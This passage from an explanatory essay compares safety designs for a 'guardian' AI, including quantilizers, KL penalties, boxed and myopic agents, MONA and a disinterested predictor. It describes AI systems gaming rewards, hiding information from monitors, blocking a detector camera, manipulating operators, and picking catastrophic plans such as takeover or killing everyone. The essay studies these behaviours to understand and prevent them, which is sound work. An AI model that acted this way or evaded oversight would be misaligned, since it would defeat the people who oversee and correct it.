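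The button also creates a risk. Pressing it makes rivals as likely as they were before, so anyone who wants to build a rival has a reason to steal the button. If there is a 10% chance that someone steals and presses it on the first day, Plan C's chance of success falls from 0.97 to about 0.88. Most makers would probably accept that in exchange for being able to stop the guardian. But a guardian that maximizes only its chance of success would choose a plan without a button, so its makers would have to require one.

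### Do impact measures help with large tasks at all?

Supporters see an impact measure as a safeguard for when an AI's goal is wrong. *Reframing Impact*, a series by the AI researcher Alex Turner, claims that its proposal might be the first to stop a powerful AI from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective". That would be very valuable for a narrow mandate, which is certain to leave things out. In a later discussion, one participant suspected, with low confidence, that a measure can do at most two of three things: allow large effects, work without an agreed description of the world, and assume almost nothing about human values. If so, the makers of a guardian, which needs to have large effects, would have to supply either the description or the values.

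Turner also collected arguments against impact measures in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. It begins with Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner's work but thought it very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner's own reasons include the possibility that a good measure makes it much harder for an AI to do anything useful. Another is that a penalty takes time to tune and uses computing power, so companies in a hurry to beat competitors will be tempted to leave it out.

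One respondent in the same discussion on LessWrong compared low impact to politeness, like walking down a street without startling the birds. The respondent expected an aligned AI to behave this way, but doubted that anyone could make the rest of alignment easier by solving impact separately. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argues more generally that impact measures could help in several ways, and that some critics fault them for failing at something nobody intended them to do.

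Christiano's objection, which Turner quotes, is the most relevant to guardians. People will want AI to help them negotiate, enforce agreements and manage accelerating change. Christiano asks in what sense the terrible outcomes of using AI this way would involve more impact than the intended ones. The world might also go wrong gradually, over months or years, without any single effect large enough to trigger a penalty. He thinks low impact is what people need once they have the technology to transform the world, have all decided not to use it, and mainly want to avoid transforming it by accident, but he considers that situation unlikely.

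A treaty like the one from Scher and colleagues would try to create something close to it. Impact penalties might then suit the ordinary AIs that people kept using better than they would suit a guardian, because ordinary AIs mostly do small tasks. But Turner's list includes a way such a period could end, in which the first person to relax the penalty too far, or to build a powerful AI without one, "ends the game" while careful people are still using low-impact AIs to reach a more stable future.

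## Can an AI be built to stop at good enough?

An impact penalty changes which plan scores best, but the AI still searches as hard as it can for that plan. Mild optimisation is the attempt to make the AI search less hard, so that it pursues a goal only until the result is good enough. LessWrong's entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that paints one car pink and then stops, because nothing drives it to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

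Mild optimisation is easy to confuse with two simpler designs, neither of which is reliably mild. One is a goal with a ceiling, which caps the utility any outcome can have. The other is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is above a set threshold.

### Ceilings and thresholds

A ceiling on how good an outcome can be doesn't limit how sure of that outcome an AI tries to become. The guardian in the running example already has such a ceiling, since no outcome is worth more than 1, and it still kills everyone. Like the broomstick with its full cauldron, it can always make success slightly more certain, and it prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.995 chance.

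A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could stop at plan C, which disables chips. But plans D and E also pass, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which of the three it picks. If it chose at random among the plans that pass, it would kill everyone one time in three. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would add plan B and reduce this to one time in four. The rule of the minimal sufficient action at least includes a measure for choosing among them.

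Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code could easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser of some utility can be expected to get at least as much of it as a satisficer would.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its goal only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10 and expect 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the show starts.

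Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change anything. That seems right, and it makes the essay's title too strong, because a satisficer is mostly indifferent to becoming a maximiser. Indifference is still a problem, because nothing stops the change when it happens to be convenient. A guardian with a demanding threshold is also more like Sally than like an agent that has already met its target. The guardian's mandate forbids other superintelligences, so it might hesitate to build a separate maximiser, but it could rewrite itself into one without creating a rival.

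Telling the AI to use little effort has a similar loophole. If the AI is intelligent enough, the way to do a job with the least effort may be to build a second AI with no such restriction.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that limits its own search in a precise way. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer needs a trusted source, such as a prediction of what a sensible person might do, and a fraction *q*. It chooses an action in four steps:

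1. It takes all the actions the trusted source might choose, with their probabilities.
2. It ranks them by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best ones, down to the point where their probabilities add up to *q*.
4. It picks one of those at random, in the proportions in which the source would have chosen them.

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the source. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the source might take.

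The attraction is a guarantee with a very short proof. Let D(*a*) be the probability that the source takes action *a*, and Q(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. Each action that survives the third step becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the rest drop to zero, so Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) ÷ *q* for every action. Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Then

Σ Q(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ D(*a*) · *c*(*a*)

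A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction *q* of actions does at most 1/*q* times as much expected harm as the source. The limit is ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. This bound holds even if nobody can specify the harm. That is a large advantage over an impact penalty, which requires a measure of impact.

No other method with the same guarantee gets more utility than a quantilizer. If a method made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the source does, and all the hidden harm lay in that action, the method would exceed the guaranteed limit on expected harm. The most it can do is make the best actions 1/*q* times as likely as the source does and drop the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

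Quantilizers also have some protection against Armstrong's problem. If the source would hardly ever hand a decision to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either. But this depends on who the source is. Software engineers build optimisers as part of their job, so a guardian that imitated them might build one too.

The guarantee covers a single decision. If an AI quantilizes each of *n* decisions separately, a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely. At a *q* of 0.5, twenty decisions can make a sequence about a million times as likely. This is dangerous when the harm comes from a combination of actions. If each decision's harm is separate and simply adds up, the total stays within 1/*q* times the source's.

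For example, suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted source does either with equal probability. A computer records a 1 for each sale and a 0 for each purchase, and after a million trades it runs the result as a program. If the AI chose its trades to spell out the code of a hostile superintelligence, each trade would still be at most twice as likely as it is under the trusted source. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that a limit on each action doesn't adequately limit what a long sequence of actions can do.

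A guardian could avoid the problem by quantilizing once, over complete plans for the next 20 years. Its makers would then need a trusted source of 20-year plans for preventing superintelligence.

### Quantilizing a guardian

Suppose they have such a source. If asked how to prevent rivals, it would choose a reliable plan once in 100,000 times. It would choose plan E, one of those reliable plans, once in a million times. The guardian still ranks plans by their chance of success.

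| Fraction *q* | Chance of a reliable plan, including E | Chance of plan E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 100% |

With *q* at 0.01, the guardian is fairly safe, but it fails to find a reliable plan 999 times in 1,000. Making it strict enough to succeed every time gives it a one in ten chance of killing everyone. In the first three rows, one in ten reliable plans is plan E, because that is the proportion in the source. Lowering *q* to 0.00001 makes the guardian more likely to choose a plan that works, and lowering it further increases the share of those plans that cause extinction.

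Quantilizing works well on ordinary tasks, where good results are common in the source and disasters are extremely rare. If the source would write a good report one time in 20 and do something catastrophic one time in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.05 always writes a good report, and the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 50 million. A guardian's task may be the opposite, because hardly any normal behaviour stops every rival, and most of the behaviour that does is drastic.

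One repair is to discard the very top of the ranking as well. If the guardian discarded the best millionth of the source's plans and picked from the next nine millionths, it would never choose plan E and would always choose a reliable plan. But the makers would have to know that the disaster sits at the very top and how much of the ranking it takes up. If they discarded the best hundred-thousandth instead, they would lose every reliable plan, and if plan E ranked slightly lower than they thought, they would keep it.

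The other fix is to settle for less. Suppose the source would choose plan B one time in 20, and that this plan, which involves persuading governments, works 80% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.05 would then almost always choose plan B, and would choose plan E about once in 50,000 times. That would make it a much better guardian, although sceptics of weak pivotal acts would point out that people who would already choose plan B one time in 20 have little need for a superintelligence to suggest it.

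### When does quantilizing beat imitation?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an AI's true performance into the reward its designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. The demonstrations are decent, in the sense that their average hidden loss is no more than some number *k*. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be:

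| Hidden part of performance | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Gains limited, losses unlimited | Quantilizing |
| Losses limited, gains unlimited | Maximising or imitating |
| Both unlimited | Imitating only |

If the hidden part can only be a loss, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its written reward minus *k*/*q*. This guarantee fails if hidden gains can also be unlimited. The source's average may then look fine only because large hidden benefits cancel large hidden harms, and the quantilizer may drop the actions that produce the benefits while keeping those that cause the harms.

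Carey tested the idea on three simulated games, each with a reward that was slightly wrong. In Mountain Car, the player has to drive out of a valley, but the reward was for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forward, but the reward was for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the score, which players could raise with the unwanted trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers and letting it bounce there indefinitely. Carey trained the quantilizers on the best of the recorded human games. Carey and a volunteer played the 3,835 Hopper games themselves in about four hours.

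The maximisers earned high rewards in all three games by exploiting the mistake, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the true measure. Only the strictest quantilizer in Hopper, which used the top 1% of games, did substantially better than plain imitation, and the quantilizers in the other two games did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because the hidden part could only be a loss in that game. The quantilizers also learned from a limited sample of human games and copied the best ones imperfectly, and the proof doesn't account for either source of error.

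In *When to use quantilization*, also from 2019, Carey suspects that a fully general autonomous task belongs in the last row of the table, because its side effects could spread very far in both directions. A guardian's task is of this kind. Carey writes that it would be nice if some pivotal tasks could be quantilized, but that experiments are needed to find out whether they can.

Best-of-*N* selection, a close relative of quantilizing, is already common. A language model writes *N* answers, and a second model picks the one it scores highest. This makes any given answer at most *N* times as likely as it was under the original model, so the expected harm is also at most *N* times the original model's. A guardian that drew 100,000 plans from the source in the example and took the best would find a reliable one about 63% of the time and would choose plan E about 9.5% of the time.

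Picking the best of many answers also favours answers that the scoring model has overrated. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses this by penalising answers that look unlike the model's typical ones, because their scores are the least certain. This is sensible for homework problems, but the plans that work for a guardian are the atypical ones, so the same penalty would push it back towards plans that fail.

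### Penalties for straying from a trusted model

Developers of language models more often use a softer limit. They train the model to earn reward and charge it for departing from a base model, which is an earlier version that only predicts text. The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(*a*) · ln(P(*a*) ÷ D(*a*))

where P is the trained model's probability for each action and D is the base model's. The unit is the nat. A model that always does something the base model does once in 100,000 times pays ln(100,000), or about 11.5 nats.

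The guardian's divergence is 11.5 nats if it always uses reliable plans and 13.8 nats if it always uses plan E, a difference of only 2.3 nats. Any penalty low enough to let the guardian do its job therefore leaves the proportions among the reliable plans nearly unchanged, or shifts them towards plan E because plan E works slightly more often, so the risk of extinction is again at least one in ten.

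*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which the KL penalty gives almost no protection. The paper treats the reward as the sum of true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, which roughly means that larger errors become less likely only slowly as their size grows, a model can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful than the base model.

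For example, suppose the reward for the base model's output is too high by more than a million once in a trillion times. A trained model that produces such an output once in 100,000 times raises its average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the base model is less than 0.0002 nats, because it otherwise behaves like the base model. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the KL penalty works, and loosening it can keep making the model more useful.

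The same division appears if the AI takes a random action from those with a reward above a high threshold, which Kwa and colleagues suggest as a model of a satisficer. When errors are heavy-tailed, nearly all of these actions are above the threshold because of error in their reward.

They then tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random and generated texts, and the rewards looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for texts that the larger model overrated. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so a model trying to cheat would have gained very little. A reward with an upper limit also rules out this failure, and a guardian's chance of success can't exceed 1. So heavy tails are probably not the guardian's main problem.

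*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a more serious problem. The base model only predicts what the trusted people would do. In a situation nobody has been in before, a careful predictor can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions those people would never take. An AI seeking reward can find those actions and take them.

Their proof concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so past data can't distinguish them. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's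 weight (2⁻²⁰), and an AI that follows it diverges from the predictor by at most about 14 nats.

(Twenty bits is a convenient number, and a real set of such instructions would be longer. But the cost doesn't grow with the length of the AI's life or with the amount of training data, except that simple unprecedented events slowly become harder to find.)

This changes what the guardian's numbers mean. If the makers' base model gives plan E a probability of one in a million, that figure could come entirely from the model's uncertainty about what people do when a rival superintelligence is about to appear, since nobody has ever been in that position. The makers could therefore be wrong to conclude from it that one person in a million is a murderer.

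Cohen and colleagues looked for a weak version of the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. Once both sides have fallen silent, the base model assigns a high probability to further silence, so continuing it uses almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time.

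When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a worried student with silence. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget of nats is enough to produce simple, unnatural behaviour, but it doesn't test whether a stronger AI would use such a budget for something dangerous.

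Their suggested remedy is a pessimistic base model. It considers all the reasonably likely accounts of how the trusted people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the accounts differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the AI asks a person for help. With high probability, an AI that stays close to this model stays at least as close to the trusted people themselves, so it will never choose plan E if they never would.

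Nobody knows how to compute such a model efficiently. It would also ask for help most often in new situations, which a guardian would face just when it had the least time to wait for an answer. Still, when an AI has no precedent, stopping to ask is a much better way to fail than improvising.

### Aiming for a target

The methods so far all give an AI a goal to maximise and then limit how far it pursues that goal. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) drops maximising altogether. Its agent is given several measures and a set of acceptable totals, called an aspiration set, and must act so that the expected totals fall within that set. For example, an aspiration set could be an order for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than one euro each, where buying eleven would be as wrong as buying nine.

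The agent needs a complete model of its world, and that world must have no way of returning to an earlier state. Before each step, the agent works out which totals it can still reach. It then chooses any action, mixes in others if needed to pull the expected total back towards the target region, and passes an updated target to the next step. If the original target is feasible, the method guarantees that the agent meets it. Most targets can be met in many ways, so the designers can use the remaining freedom for safety, for example by preferring actions close to a default policy. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising any of these safety measures either, and suggest choosing partly at random.

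The running example shows why an aspiration needs more than one measure. Suppose the makers ask only for an 80% chance of success. The guardian could meet this target by carrying out plan B, or by killing everyone with probability 0.78 and doing nothing otherwise. To prevent the second option, the method lets the makers add a limit on the probability of extinction, say 0.1%. The guardian could then take over the world's governments with probability 0.78 instead, so they would need a limit on that too. The makers still have to list what they care about, although they only have to say how much of each bad event is tolerable.

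An upper limit on the chance of success would give the guardian a reason to stay mild. If anything above 85% counted as failure, becoming a maximiser would overshoot the target, which removes Armstrong's problem. But if a ban worked too well and the chance of success reached 95%, the guardian would have to help a rival to bring the chance back down. No sensible maker would want that, so the upper limit would have to be 1, and the guardian would again be free to choose extreme plans unless another limit excluded them.

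A related idea is to give AIs homeostatic goals, like those of a body, which keeps temperature, water and salt each near a set level. Extra water can't make up for a dangerous temperature. Roland Pihlakas has argued in posts since 2025 that AIs should have several such goals, with diminishing returns on each. For the guardian, a simple version is to maximise √*p* + *w* × √(1 − *h*), where *p* is the chance of success, *h* is true harm and *w* is the weight on avoiding harm. The square roots make the final gain in success count for less and the last remaining part of what people value count for more. The guardian now kills everyone only if *w* is below about 0.004, compared with 0.012 under the original formula. It chooses plan B for weights from about 0.9 to 115, compared with an upper limit of 70 before.

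That modest improvement takes very little effort, but it works only for harms the formula includes. It does not improve a guardian with a single homeostatic goal, such as keeping the number of rivals at zero.

### An AI that wants something cheap

All of these designs assume the makers know what the AI is trying to achieve. But training may also leave it with preferences nobody intended, such as wanting a high score on every task. Some safety researchers proposed in 2026 that developers should satisfy such preferences when they are easy to satisfy, as long as the developers don't catch the AI undermining them. For example, an AI that wants a high score would get nearly the full score for any honest attempt, plus a small bonus for good work.

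Supporters argue that a satisfied AI has little to gain from a takeover. If it thinks developers are 95% likely to keep their promise to reward it, and a takeover has an 80% chance of getting it the same reward, cooperating is the better choice, but not if the takeover is 99% likely to succeed. Supporters accept that the arrangement won't work for AIs vastly more powerful than people, and they see it mainly as a way to get honest safety research from earlier ones.

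Satisfying an AI's wants could also make things worse. Suppose nine-tenths of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and one-tenth is a wish for power. Once the wish for high scores is satisfied, the wish for power drives most of its decisions. A satisfied AI may also become lazy. And developers first have to find out what the AI wants. When one supporter of the approach offered Claude Opus 4.6 either a $50 donation to charity or a 90% chance of some cheap thing it wanted more, the model mostly denied having such preferences and in one case settled for the donation.

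A guardian AI's mandate is hard to satisfy. Giving it high scores might stop it from cheating on its reports, but if its actual goal is a world without rivals, nobody can give it that in advance.

### Why combine mildness with an impact penalty?

Mild optimisation and impact penalties might each cover a weakness in the other. An AI with an impact penalty but no mildness tries as hard as possible to push its measured impact towards zero, which was Yudkowsky's worry about nanotechnology. If the measure has a small flaw, the AI will probably find it. An AI that is mild but has no penalty might settle on an easy plan that happens to cover the galaxy in pink cars. *Mild optimization* recommends using both, along with a small and clearly achievable goal, so that if one safeguard is faulty, another still works.

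To see how much mildness can help, suppose that one plan in 100 does the job with little harm, and one in 10,000 is a disaster that the impact measure mistakenly scores as almost harmless. An AI that examines a million plans and takes the one with the lowest measured impact will find about a hundred disasters and choose one of them. With the same flawed measure, an AI that examines plans in random order and accepts the first that does the job with an acceptable measured impact will choose a disaster only about 1% of the time.

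The advantage disappears for the guardian. If only one plan in 100,000 reliably stops rivals without doing great harm, and one in 10,000 is a disaster that the measure still misses, ten disasters pass for every good plan. If those disasters also stop rivals, the first plan the mild guardian accepts is a disaster about 91% of the time.

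## Is it safer to limit the AI's means, knowledge and time than its goal?

A mild guardian chooses badly when disastrous plans outnumber good ones among those it can find. Its makers could therefore restrict the plans available to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions several ways to do this with any AI agent: narrow what it knows, restrict the actions it can take, let it plan only a short way ahead, or have a more trustworthy AI check its proposals. The goal could then stay as crude as "prevent rivals", because the guardian couldn't use the worst ways of achieving it. In the running example, an ideal limit would remove plan D (the takeover) and plan E (killing everyone), and leave plan B (persuading governments) and perhaps plan C (disabling chips).

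### Forbidden plans and allowed plans

If the makers forbid killing, a guardian that maximises its chance of success will look for a plan that works almost as well, such as sedating everyone permanently. If they forbid sedation too, it might move everyone to camps without computers. Each ban lowers the guardian's chance of success only slightly, and the plan it switches to is about as bad as the one before.

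Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern in an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Once it is more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. The AI then considers cocaine, a new drug that isn't on the list, a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to administer it, and an advertising campaign for it. After the programmers patch the last of these, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit, and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

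An AI banned from one plan will find similar plans attractive. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the banned behaviour probably scored very well by the AI's own standard, since the AI was attempting it. Similar behaviour will probably score well too.

A ban can work in a setting as simple as noughts and crosses, where anyone can check that no other square does the same job as the centre. The problem arises when the AI searches for the best way to reach a goal, the world is too complicated for anyone to list every similar plan, and the AI has no exact account of what people value. All three conditions hold for a guardian with a narrow mandate.

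Christiano agreed with most of this, but he thought sensible developers wouldn't build an AI that maximises one thing while penalising a few bad solutions, because that approach looked "totally doomed". Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to end up searching for the best option, whatever their developers called the design.

Arbital recommends listing what the AI may do rather than what it may not do. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of drastic plan and the makers think of 990. If they forbid only those, ten kinds remain available, and the guardian needs only one. If there are also 1,000 kinds of acceptable plan and the makers allow only the 990 they think of, the guardian loses ten acceptable kinds, which is a much less serious mistake.

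An allowed list moves the difficulty into its entries. "Send evidence to governments" could cover forged evidence, and "disable AI chips" could cover the chips in a hospital. Entries that are harmless on their own might also be harmful together. An allowed list therefore removes D and E only if no combination of entries amounts to either. Another weakness, which matters for guardians in particular, is that people who want to build a rival can search for gaps too. If the guardian may disable only certain chips, they will look for the most similar kind that it may not disable.

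### An AI that doesn't know how

The makers could also limit the guardian's abilities so that it can't think of the worst plans. Arbital's *Limited AGI* argues that it is better for an AI never to run a dangerous search than to run one that its makers hope will return a safe answer. A task AGI needs only enough ability for its task, so in principle it could do without the rest.

Limiting an AI's abilities is hard because more ability helps with almost any task, so designers would have to stop the AI from seeking it in a great many places. Specific abilities also usually grow out of general ones, as in Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars. An AI that simply calculates which action best serves its goal may have no "drive" or "emotion" for designers to remove, as people sometimes suggest they do.

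One limit of this kind, which the entry calls "behaviorism", would stop the AI from modelling other minds except in ways its makers have approved. This should make the AI worse at manipulating its operators, and it probably makes the takeover harder too. But on its own, the limit removes plan B, the gentlest useful plan, which relies on psychology far more than plan C does. It leaves the worst plan, killing everyone, which requires hardly any psychology because a pathogen works whatever its victims believe.

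In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that an AI's task can be bounded even if its knowledge of the world is not. A translation system, for example, translates better if it knows more. This seems right for a system that only has to produce a text. But a guardian's task extends to anything that might help or hinder a rival, so its knowledge is much easier to turn into drastic plans.

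### Narrow tools in place of one agent

Drexler's alternative to a single powerful agent is a large collection of AI services, each performing a task for people. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services, but the collection wouldn't behave like one agent with one goal. An advisory service, for example, could present several options with their expected costs, benefits and risks without having been trained to get a particular one accepted.

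In a guardian built this way, one service might estimate where the world's AI chips are, another might look for suspicious electricity use, and a third might draft reports. Officials would decide what to do. None of the services has "prevent rivals" as its goal, so killing people wouldn't advance any service's goal. Plans B and C remain available, and the officials' values matter more than the AI's.

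Drexler grants that services reduce the problem of controlling a general AI without solving it. They could also empower bad actors and make it easier for somebody to build a dangerous agent, which is what a guardian is supposed to prevent. Even so, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours AI that is "problem-oriented" and tends towards specific domains over an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy.

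A much harsher proposal would use narrow AI as a police force. Its supporters worry that Goertzel's nanny would itself be superintelligent and hard to control, so they would replace it with a global surveillance state. Narrow AI would predict who might build a superintelligence or commit terrorism, so that the authorities could stop them in advance. Supporters point out that China already uses a more limited system against ordinary crime. Under the plan, the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The superpower would then extend its control to all potentially dangerous people.

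This removes plan E from an AI's options. But the first step is plan D with people in charge. The proposal therefore avoids having to align a superintelligence by accepting the takeover that a guardian's makers should want to avoid more than anything except extinction.

The police would also make mistakes. Suppose they watch eight billion people, 10,000 of whom intend to build a rival, and wrongly flag one in every 1,000 innocent people. They would flag about eight million innocent people, or 800 for every person who intends to build a rival. If they watched only the 100,000 people with the right skills, they would flag at most about 100 innocent people, and human investigators could check those cases.

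### A mandate that expires

Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to hand over power within 200 years. A guardian's makers could set a much shorter term, such as one year, and let people decide at the end of each term whether to renew it.

If rivals appear at the same yearly rates as before, plan B has a 98.9% chance of getting through one year, and plan E, which kills everyone, has a 99.9995% chance. Killing everyone therefore adds only about 0.011 to the chance of success, compared with 0.20 over 20 years. To make plan B better than plan E, the weight on harm has to exceed only about 0.011 with a one-year mandate, compared with about 0.2 with a 20-year mandate.

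The advantage is much smaller for harm that people can undo. Disabling chips for one year presumably does about a twentieth as much harm as disabling them for 20 years, so the harm falls roughly as fast as the benefit, and the weight at which the guardian switches from C to B stays close to 1. A short mandate helps most against permanent harm, and it doesn't help at all if the guardian gives harm no weight.

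The goal also has to expire when the authority does. A guardian that never wants a rival to exist, but loses its power at the end of the year, has a strong reason to keep its power or do something permanent before then. A goal that covers only the current year removes that reason, but nothing in that goal would stop the guardian from using a method that corrodes chips this year and poisons the water supply the next.

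### Rewards that end before the world changes

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI that should gain nothing from power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a time limit, and the AI tries to maximize only its total reward in the current episode. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before it opens, and the AI gets zero reward for the remaining steps.

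The AI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward it optimizes for. Even if it knew exactly how to take over the world, doing so wouldn't raise its score.

That reasoning works only if the AI believes it. The AI might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, the AI's experience fits this theory and the correct one equally well.

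Cohen and colleagues therefore make the AI favour theories that need little memory during an episode. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward needs memory to track the outside world while the episode runs. The correct theory should need less, because it can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. If this assumption holds, the probability that the AI eventually settles on harmless theories approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases.

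They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The AI lets this mentor choose its actions in some episodes, but does so less and less often. The evidence for the assumption about memory is modest. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard, those that dealt with larger environments used more memory. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, because it has to simulate the whole world many times over. And the theorem covers only what happens eventually, while the arguments about the period before that are informal.

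A guardian of this kind could write the evidence for plan B, and people would have to do everything else. It would have no reason to want a takeover or an extinction, but also none to avoid recommending one. The operator rewards advice before anyone knows whether it is good, so the AI gains from being convincing.

Cohen and colleagues consider this safe enough to fix by trial and error, for example by asking the AI in a later episode for the best case against its earlier proposal. But a guardian's errors could be serious. If a guardian gives one piece of advice a day for 20 years, and one piece in 10,000 contains a fatal mistake that people act on without noticing, the chance of at least one such mistake is just over half.

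### Training an AI to look one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related idea on real language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that come later, so an AI can learn to set up a cheat in one step and profit from it in another. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives each action credit only for

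immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The AI can still learn long plans, but it learns them only from what the overseer expects to work and never from the actual results.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made poor code look good. The MONA version earned less measured reward but did better on separate, proper tests. Each method had ten training runs.

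The second experiment concerned loans. The AI first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers deliberately biased the data so that nationality predicted the right answer 100% of the time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary AI learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. The monitor detected almost none of this, and its average penalties were below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary AI's performance fell sharply, while the MONA version's stayed about the same. The MONA version scored roughly as well as possible without using nationality.

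In the third, an agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. An agent that looked one step ahead and had accurate approval scores pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well.

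These are small tests, two of them with only two steps, but they show that the method can prevent cheating that the overseer can't detect. The more important finding for guardians is that approval has to come from a forecast and not from results. When approval depended on what happened after a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, the AI went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

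### Can a task last for decades this way?

A guardian's makers therefore couldn't reward it for the absence of rivals. This is a smaller loss than it sounds, because they couldn't wait 20 years for a training signal anyway. Instead, they would reward each step according to whether the overseers expected it to help and approved of where it led. Plans B and C would survive to the extent that the overseers understood them. A slow takeover would require many steps that looked good to the overseers, which provides some protection unless the overseers themselves wanted a takeover.

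MONA doesn't protect against harm that the AI can do in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say each step must therefore be safely smaller than anything that could be unacceptably dangerous on its own. If a guardian can release a pathogen in one action, no convenient step size is small enough. MONA also doesn't remove motives that the AI picked up elsewhere in its training. And it gives up strategies that are good for reasons nobody can foresee, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

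So an AI with short-sighted training can still do a long task, but its supervisors have to judge the long-term effects of each step. If they can't tell which steps will still look wise in 20 years, neither the boxed AI nor the MONA version has any reason to correct them.

### Advice from a disinterested predictor

The "Scientist AI", proposed as a guardrail for other systems, goes further in that it is meant to have no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for it so far.

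Their predictor learns from text that its developers have relabelled. They mark most sentences as records that somebody made a claim, and treat only direct measurements, proofs and similar evidence as established facts. To explain why somebody made a claim, the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. This should keep it from just imitating people, including their wish to survive or persuade. Its training also never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to influence what people do with them.

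The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. Such predictors should be rare, and nothing in training searches for them. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

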